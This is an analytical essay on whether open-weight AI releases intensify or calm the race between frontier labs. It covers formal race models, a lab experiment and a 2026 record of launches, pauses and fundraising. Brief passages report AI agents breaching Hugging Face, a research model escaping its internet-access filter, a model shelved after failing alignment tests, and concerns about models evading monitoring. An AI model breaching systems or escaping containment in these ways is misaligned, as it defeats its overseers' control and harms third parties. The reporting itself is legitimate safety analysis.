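Each side adds effort until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of expected winnings. For the leader, that extra gain is V × a × the laggard's effort, divided by the square of the formula's denominator. For the laggard, it is V × a × the leader's effort, divided by the same square. Both gains must equal one dollar, so the two sides spend the same amount:

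effort of each side = Va ÷ (1 + a)²

The table starts with a prize of 100 and a leader whose effort counts four times as much.

| Case | Prize | Leader's advantage (a) | Effort of each side | Leader's chance | Leader's expected gain | Laggard's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |
| Only the prize shrinks | 60 | 4 | 9.6 | 80% | 38.4 | 2.4 |
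| Only the gap narrows | 100 | 1.5 | 24 | 60% | 36 | 16 |
| Both change | 60 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 60% | 21.6 | 9.6 |

The smaller prize alone cuts effort by 40%, and the narrower gap alone raises it by 50%. Together they cut effort by only 10%, from 16 to 14.4, although the leader's expected gain falls by two-thirds.

With the leader's advantage at 1.5, effort falls only if the prize drops below about 67 (16 ÷ 0.24). A release that cut the prize to 80 would raise effort from 16 to 19.2 and reduce the leader's expected gain to 28.8, less than half its previous level. A laggard can therefore deny the leader rents and still make the race more intense.

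The effect of a release also depends on the starting gap. Effort can never exceed a quarter of the prize, which it reaches when the two sides are equal. If the leader's advantage starts at 4, effort is 16% of the prize, so cutting the prize by more than 36% lowers effort however far the gap closes. If the advantage starts at 9, the cut must exceed 64% to guarantee this, and if it starts at 1.5, a cut of just over 4% is enough. An open release is therefore most likely to intensify a race when the leader was far ahead and the release hardly affects its prices. Nobody has measured this advantage for AI developers, and a lead in months doesn't translate directly into it.

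### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Developers in the contest compete by spending money, but they can also gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds a powerful AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If it succeeds, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e.

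Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It is also the size of the prize, as a share of what success is worth to the winner. Enmity ranges from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the top team is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the top team's level. The runner-up would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. By staying second it expects (1 − e) × s. The top team chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking doesn't pay:

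winner's safety = Δ ÷ e

If the capability gap is at least as large as enmity, the winner chooses full safety. Otherwise, the winner takes less care as the gap narrows or enmity rises.

| Case | Gap | Enmity | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| Only the gap halves | 0.15 | 0.60 | 25% | 75% |
| Only enmity halves | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
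| Both halve | 0.15 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| Gap halves, enmity falls by a third | 0.15 | 0.40 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

An open release therefore reduces the risk in this model only if it cuts enmity by a larger percentage than it cuts the gap.

Lower profits don't always reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. A promise to donate half would halve effective enmity if every team valued the donations as highly as its own profits, but would leave it unchanged if the teams considered the donations worthless. In that case, the winner and losers would each get half as much from a success, so winning would still be worth the same multiple of losing.

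A free model turns developers' profits into savings for customers, which a developer may not value. If so, the model's effect on enmity (the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, as a share of the winner's) depends on whose profits it reduces. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser, so enmity is 0.6. If the free model reduces the winner's payoff by 0.3 and leaves the loser's unchanged, enmity falls to 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If it reduces both payoffs by 30%, enmity stays at 0.6. The first case seems more likely because monopoly profits go mostly to the winner, but a release that also ruins the losers' business would do less to calm the race.

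Publishing an AI model also lets everyone test how capable the laggard is. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take the fewest risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies the race model's formulas to capabilities from 0 to 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
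|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Anyone can already test much of a closed model's ability through an API, so an open release probably adds little information. Its effect on the number of teams could matter more. In the bottom row, going from two teams to five raises the risk by 23 or 24 percentage points. More teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Adding teams then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking chances.

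### When catching up makes a laggard safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which closing the capability gap reduces the risk. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. Each can deploy a version now or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

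In one numerical example, a state that deploys the most powerful version of a technology it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it deploys a version one level below its limit, the chance is 1%. A laggard will accept the 11% risk if it badly wants to win and its cruder technology has a fair chance of winning. After it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk, so the smaller gap makes both states safer.

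A laggard that has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, deploys nothing while it is behind. If it catches up, both states start deploying and the shared risk rises.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, within certain limits on the other parameters, the result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the laggard's weaker technology ends the race.

| Enmity × that chance | Laggard while behind | Effect of catching up on risk |
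|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 2% in the example) | Waits | None, because both states wait until the technology is safe |
| Medium | Waits | Raises it |
| High | Deploys at the limit of its knowledge | Lowers it |

Higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, so any reduction in enmity from an open release cannot increase the risk. The effect of narrowing the capability gap depends on who downloads the model. A strong laggard that was already taking risks might take fewer, but a developer that had given up might become a serious competitor. Stafford and colleagues similarly argue that in a world with few technological secrets, greater openness could sharply increase risk by making weak laggards capable.

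A public release usually helps several laggards at once. In a version of the model with three states, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity is low, and a three-way tie when it is high.

A free model could also make agreements harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard does not pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The laggard has less reason to accept if it can download the equivalent of what the leader would share.

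### Gan's hurdle for slowing down

Gan (2026) examines how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts a month's delay in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, labs race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all the labs would have earned.

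Gan models the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Delay usually lowers the total hazard because safety researchers have more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month", so a value of 1% is a reduction of 0.01 in the total hazard.

A lab that arrives a month sooner gains in two ways. It gets its profits earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It also improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π ÷ N when N equal labs are racing. Against this, the lab counts only its own stake in the added danger, which is one Nth of the value of a month. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

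racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π ÷ (Π + NB)

Here Π is the prize, B is what each surviving lab is worth without it, π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. A lab delays only if the value of a month is at least as high as the hurdle.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting profits sooner | r | 0.25% |
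| Ignoring the danger to other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Competing for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total for three racing labs | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

If a rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab could get ahead and the industry would take all of the danger into account. With these numbers, racing labs devote half of their computing to capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they devote 0.06% of their computing to it, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

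Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed a prize of three times B. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The 7.5% is therefore the competitive pressure needed to explain such a fast race, and nobody has observed it in the market.

With the chosen κ of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If customers could easily switch to a free model later, arriving early would be worth less and κ would be lower. Halving κ cuts the research share to 8% and the risk to 49%. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads have a large effect on who wins.

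### Half the prize and a fourth racer

Suppose a free model halves the prize, from 3B to 1.5B, but also lets a fourth lab join the race. The new lab cuts the prize's share of industry value to 27% (1.5 ÷ 5.5). The hurdle is then 4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 0.27, or about 7.1% a month, down from 8.3% before the release.

| Labs | Prize | Prize's share of industry value | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
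| 3 | 3B | 50% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1.5B | 33% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 3B | 43% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 1.5B | 27% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 1.5B | 23% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 1.5B | 20% | 9.0% |

Adding a fourth lab cancels more than half of the reduction from the smaller prize. The prize has to fall by about 37% for four labs to race no harder than three did. If three labs join instead of one, the hurdle is higher than before the release, even though the prize has halved.

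Gan's sensitivity tests imply that labs with a hurdle of 7.1% would devote between 25% and 50% of their computing to research, with a 66% to 75% chance of catastrophe. This modest improvement on the original race assumes that adding a fourth lab does not change the total danger at any given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle falls to 5.4%, but four labs create a third more danger than three at the same pace.

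The fourth lab in this example is equal to the others, but a lab that starts from published weights would probably be behind. With Gan's κ, a modest lag makes little difference. If the new lab were four months behind, Epoch AI's average lag for open models in 2026, the leader's odds against it would be only 1.35 to 1.

The labs in Gan's model all start level, but the payoff formula also shows the effect of a gap. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and arriving another month sooner improves its expected payoff by 2.1% through better odds. If the rivals catch up, the same month is worth 2.5%. If the prize also halves, the month is worth 1.7%. As in the simple contest, a narrower gap makes the leader race harder, but a large enough cut in the prize outweighs this effect.

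### Publication by every lab

Gan's paper contains a stronger case for openness. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier, so research no longer improves any lab's odds of winning. Each lab's research also brings every lab's arrival forward, along with the danger. A lab therefore weighs all the danger its work adds against its own gain from earlier profits, and the hurdle falls to r.

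In the calibration, ending the competition for the prize while the labs keep their findings private reduces the research share to 0.33%. Immediate publication reduces it to 0.06%, as does a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Releases come after a lag, which gives the publisher a head start and brings back part of the contest. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

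A laggard's release falls short in a more basic way, because the leaders don't publish their own models. They can study the laggard's model while keeping their own discoveries secret, so they still compete for first place. Published weights also reveal less than research findings do, since the developer may not explain how it trained the model.

The benefit is limited if price pressure slows only one leader. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule common to all three labs would achieve.

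### Races in which a leader can pause

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work.

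| Assumption | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Any number of labs | Two firms | Two states |
| Choice | One fixed research share | Any speed, at any time | Race or pause, once |
| Reward | A prize when the race ends | Profits throughout, which depend on both firms' capabilities | An advantage for the winner |
| Gap | Labs start level | Can open and close | Fixed |
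| Safety | Improves with time and safety research | A threshold that rises at a constant rate | No risk for a winner that paused, 15% for one that raced |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster becomes possible once the better firm's capability passes a safety threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, two equal firms at the threshold do better by advancing with it than by racing forever when

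disaster rate ≥ (1 − speed of safety progress) × (α − β)

Suppose α is 20%, β is 10%, the firms' top speed is one unit of capability a year, and safety advances at half that speed. Holding back together is then better if the disaster rate is at least 5% a year. If free models reduce what extra capability earns, so that α falls to 15%, holding back together is better if the rate is at least 2.5%.

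Firms may race even when both would do better by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms race when the danger is low and follow the model's cautious strategy when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Under the cautious strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they both race if they are too far above the threshold and both pause otherwise. A release that closes the gap could therefore lead both firms to pause, or it could prompt the leader to resume racing.

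Firms also find restraint harder when they can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. Open weights help only slightly, since they reveal a finished model but not what the developer is working on.

Roussel and colleagues give formulas for how bad losing control must be for each state to prefer pausing, expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table uses their lower level of uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a multiple of 3. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0.5 if the loser gets half as much as the winner.

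| Winner's advantage | Leader's chance if both pause | Laggard joins a pause if the cost exceeds | Leader pauses alone if the cost exceeds | Result at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 3.56 | 1.35 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1 | 62% | 2.22 | 6.45 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.28 | 0.18 | Both pause |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 | 2.72 | Both pause |

In this example, a smaller gap makes the laggard more willing to join a pause, because it has a better chance of winning without taking risks. The smaller gap also makes the leader less willing to pause alone, because the laggard could overtake it more easily. Halving the winner's advantage makes both more willing to pause. But the advantage in this model includes military and political power, which cheaper access to today's models might barely reduce.

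Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about danger. Two states each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and they race to deploy once its value reaches

cost of deployment ÷ ((1 − 2 × follower's share) × chance that it is safe)

If deployment costs $10 billion and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize must exceed $20 billion for deployment to be worthwhile when the follower gets nothing, and $40 billion when the follower gets a quarter of the prize. A smaller prize therefore delays deployment and leaves more time for safety research.

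The harm from a catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula. Both states would suffer it equally whichever deployed, so it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a developer can make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down, so greater danger does slow the race.

### Theorems and chosen numbers

The theorems in these papers show what follows from their assumptions, but real developers may not behave as assumed. The size of an effect usually depends on numbers the modeler chose.

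| Model | Follows from the assumptions | Depends on chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player contest | Effort rises with the prize and as the gap narrows | Whether a given release raises or lowers effort |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety is the gap divided by enmity, if capabilities are public | The risk in any particular race |
| Stafford and colleagues | Closing the gap can raise or lower risk | The point at which the effect changes direction |
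| Gan | The hurdle formula, its rise with more labs, and the effect of immediate publication | The 8.3% and 7.1% hurdles and all probabilities of catastrophe |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Low danger leads to racing and high danger rules it out | Which range AI development is in |
| Roussel and colleagues | The formulas for when each state pauses | The 15% risk from racing and the results in the table above |
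| Tan | The cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out | The value at which states deploy |

An open release that halves the prize and adds a fourth lab slows the race in Gan's first calibration but slightly speeds it up in the second. The second calibration lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, which reduces the value of a month and therefore the competitive pressure needed to explain the same race. The racing hurdle for three labs is then only 1.7%, and the release raises it to about 1.8%. Halving the prize has less effect because there is less competitive pressure to remove, while the fourth lab still adds 0.25 percentage points because each lab then ignores more of the danger it creates.

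The formula also gives a pace only if the value of a month rises as labs do more research. When Gan assumed a race of less than about 13 months, labs would not choose the 50% research share at any value of κ.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race for money. The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. In that model, when the final prize far outweighs the income from each round and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off playing safe if the maximum risk of a setback is above 33%, but unsafe play spreads unless that risk is above about 78%.

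The experiment's analysis covered 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. In every round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The participant who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and in a tie each participant won half.

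Winners and tied players could lose everything in a setback. The three treatments differed only in the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

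The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their opponents. When the race was level, participants who had just played safe had 80% to 90% higher odds of switching to unsafe if their opponent had just played unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the participant's first-round choice. After a round in which the participant had played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated odds rose slightly with a lead. Participants also fell behind because of their earlier choices, not because they were assigned to, so the gap may not have caused what they did next.

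The prize was 100 units in every treatment, although a smaller prize would have best approximated the effect of an open release on profits. In a nine-round race, the average length, two participants who always play safe earn 59 units each, including half of the prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a participant who makes a single unsafe choice against an opponent who always plays safe has only a 10% risk of a setback and otherwise wins the whole prize, which raises expected earnings to 99 units. With a prize of 10, the same choice would raise them only from 14 to 18.

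## What leading labs did after strong open releases

Any effect of open releases on how leading labs behave should be easiest to find after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, which both shook the stock market. If open competition makes leaders hurry, they should have launched models at shorter intervals afterwards. If it deters them, they should have delayed models, cut research or struggled to raise money. OpenAI delayed models and struggled to raise money after K3, but the reasons on record mostly concern safety and rivals with closed models.

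### The releases Altman promised after R1

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 on 27 January 2025, a week after its release. In a post on X quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he praised what R1 could do for its price and promised that "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that he also said OpenAI was mostly looking forward to continuing its research plans.

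| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 57 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 48 |

The intervals got shorter, but R1 probably explains little of that. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, four days after Altman's promise. He had already written on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks.

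BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman meant the full o3 model, which OpenAI had unveiled in December. Customers had to wait another 79 days for it. OpenAI is more likely to have brought GPT-4.5 forward, but Anthropic had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before GPT-4.5, so OpenAI also had a closed competitor to respond to.

R1 had a clearer effect on how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed customers. DeepSeek's model displayed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI hid most of its models' reasoning. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, and he credited R1. This is unusually direct evidence that an open release changed a leader's behavior, though the change was easy to make and had nothing to do with the pace of research.

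Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that his company had been following DeepSeek for more than a year. He said three to five American companies, and now one Chinese company, could build models at or near the frontier, and he discussed what this meant for export controls.

### Launches before and after Kimi K3

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" within a week of its announcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). The three leading American developers then made seven major launches between September and November.

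Most of those dates come from Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The dates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 follow from Raschka's measurements of how far open models trail. The table's last column compares only each developer's top models, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells as a cheaper alternative to Fable.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Days since its previous top model |
|---|---|---|---|
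| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (selected users) | Anthropic | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 63 |
| First half of July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 announced | Moonshot | |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 84 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 49 to 64 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69 |
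| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | 75 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 36 |

Although there were seven launches in 78 days, Anthropic took longer to replace Fable 5 than it had taken to follow Mythos Preview, and OpenAI took longer to replace GPT-6 Astra than it had taken to replace GPT-5.6. The autumn was crowded partly because Google, which according to Huxiu had long lagged at the frontier, returned with two strong models in five weeks. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 in the third quarter, so a count of every launch would be higher.

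K3 came too late to have prompted the first of these models. When K3 launched, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that OpenAI was already building GPT-6 and Anthropic was building Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra came out 49 days after K3's announcement, much less than the roughly four months Anthropic took to release Fable 5 after pretraining ended. K3 could still have affected the final testing, the price or the launch date.

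The dates alone are also poor evidence because strong open releases have become frequent. K3's weights came out on 27 July, followed by Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August, Muse Spark Open on 15 October, Mistral Large 4 on 29 October and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Five of the leaders' seven launches fell within three weeks after one of these releases. But so did 57% of all days between 16 July and 5 December, so if the seven launches had been on random dates, about four would have fallen in those windows.

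### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI began slowing its work on Astra about three weeks after K3 appeared.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development and expanded testing | Possible "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold | Astra's abilities and a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
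| Late September | Paused training of its most powerful models | A model's escape from a restricted environment |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news of the first delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

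The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing used by the monitored work by roughly 20%. The statement attributes the pause to the two security problems and doesn't mention open competitors.

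TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the September pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filter that limited its internet access. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI then scrapped the release of a new model after its own researchers raised concerns. Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October, one to two months after GPT-6 Astra. Customers instead waited 75 days for GPT-6.2.

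These decisions suggest that a leading lab can still be cautious when it faces open competition. Free models were getting stronger at the time, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the September pause had hurt its competitive position. A shortage of computing power may have made the pause easier to bear, because a company that is already turning customers away loses fewer sales when it delays a model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription in September.

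However, the public record probably contains more delays than shortcuts, because OpenAI has reason to announce that it paused a model for safety, while a company that cuts a month of testing to compete with a free model has no reason to announce it. Outsiders can't tell whether competition from K3 shortened Astra's delay, because they don't know how long OpenAI would have tested Astra if K3 didn't exist.

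### Anthropic's looser safeguards

Anthropic, by contrast, released two less restrictive models on 1 September, Fable 5.1 and an updated Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that they intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too much legitimate work.

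Open models may have added to that pressure. Hugging Face's switch to a Z.ai model after the July breach showed that customers didn't have to accept refusals. But OpenAI's models were another alternative, and Axios attributes the change to customer complaints in general.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean more danger. If 90 of every 100 medical questions that the old safeguards stopped were harmless, Anthropic could let 85 more through without answering any dangerous ones. To find out whether competition made the company less careful, an outside tester would have to compare how many dangerous requests each version answers.

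### Conditions for slowing down together

By September, leaders were openly discussing slowing AI development. Altman told staff that he was open to coordinating a slowdown with rival labs. Siddiqui connects this with resignations, researchers' warnings and the security incidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

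In November, Pachocki proposed basing such an agreement on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and falls as models improve. Labs would agree on a series of limits, and no lab would cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He offered to collaborate, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning. According to Huxiu, he also wanted to take into account how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

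On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Anthropic's conditions for slowing down go beyond its rivals doing the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down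 alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

These proposals mainly concern safety, but open developers could make such an agreement expensive for the leaders. In the earlier example, each month of lead is worth $600 million. If the leaders stop at a shared limit for six months and an open model catches up after four, each leader with a lead worth that much loses $1.2 billion over the last two months. They would avoid this loss if the open developer also accepted the limit or couldn't advance without distilling a newer model.

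The statement that comes closest to linking slower development with open rivals is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He was worried about China getting ahead, which would concern him just as much if Moonshot and Alibaba kept their weights private. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he thought it was racing OpenAI, another closed developer.

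### Who could still raise money

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its public offering on 19 November. Huxiu puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including a private sale made at the same time. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price.

OpenAI was much less successful at raising money in the same months. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion, and it gave investors more time.

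Anthropic still found buyers for its shares when it went public, which suggests that K3 had not frightened investors away from closed models in general. The company sells mainly to businesses and programmers, who can switch to open models more easily than most customers, and investors had plenty of warning. In June, six weeks before K3, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted an executive who called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that Nvidia's open models could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Investors might have paid more if there had been no open models, but the offering is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of money.

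Investors had other reasons to hesitate over OpenAI. One who owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's offering. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said investors' main concern was trust, followed by how the company would earn money from its huge number of consumers. Forlini suggests slower revenue growth could also be a reason. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 can't explain the early trouble, because OpenAI cut its target and extended the deadline before that model came out.

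OpenAI was not yet short of cash after missing its target. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Huxiu reports that it expected to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, $130 billion would last about three years. The lower valuation also dilutes existing shareholders only slightly more, since OpenAI has to sell 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4% to raise $20 billion.

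Suppliers' ability to borrow may be a more serious constraint on OpenAI. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfill a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. In early December, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as lenders worried about OpenAI's finances. If Oracle has to pay more to borrow, OpenAI's future computing could become more expensive or arrive later.

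Companies across the industry were still planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers when K3 appeared, 18 months after R1 cast doubt on the need for ever more computing power.

### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

In June, about a month before K3 launched, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Leading labs might therefore have appeared to speed up after K3 only because customers could buy their best models again.

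AI was also making the leaders' own research faster. In the four weeks to 18 October, active experimenters at OpenAI each ran 1.68 times as many experiments as the previous year's baseline, according to Huxiu. Launches would probably have come closer together even without a free rival. Price cuts are also hard to attribute to open releases, because lower serving costs can cause them too. In August, the same month as some of its price cuts, OpenAI presented its own chip for running models in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The chip was probably too new to have lowered OpenAI's costs by then, but a company that expects lower costs can cut prices early to win customers.

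Leading labs may also have adjusted their plans before R1 or K3 was released, as the incumbent in Xu and colleagues' model adjusts its prices in advance. Anthropic had been following DeepSeek for a year before R1, and companies were already complaining about the cost of Claude before K3.

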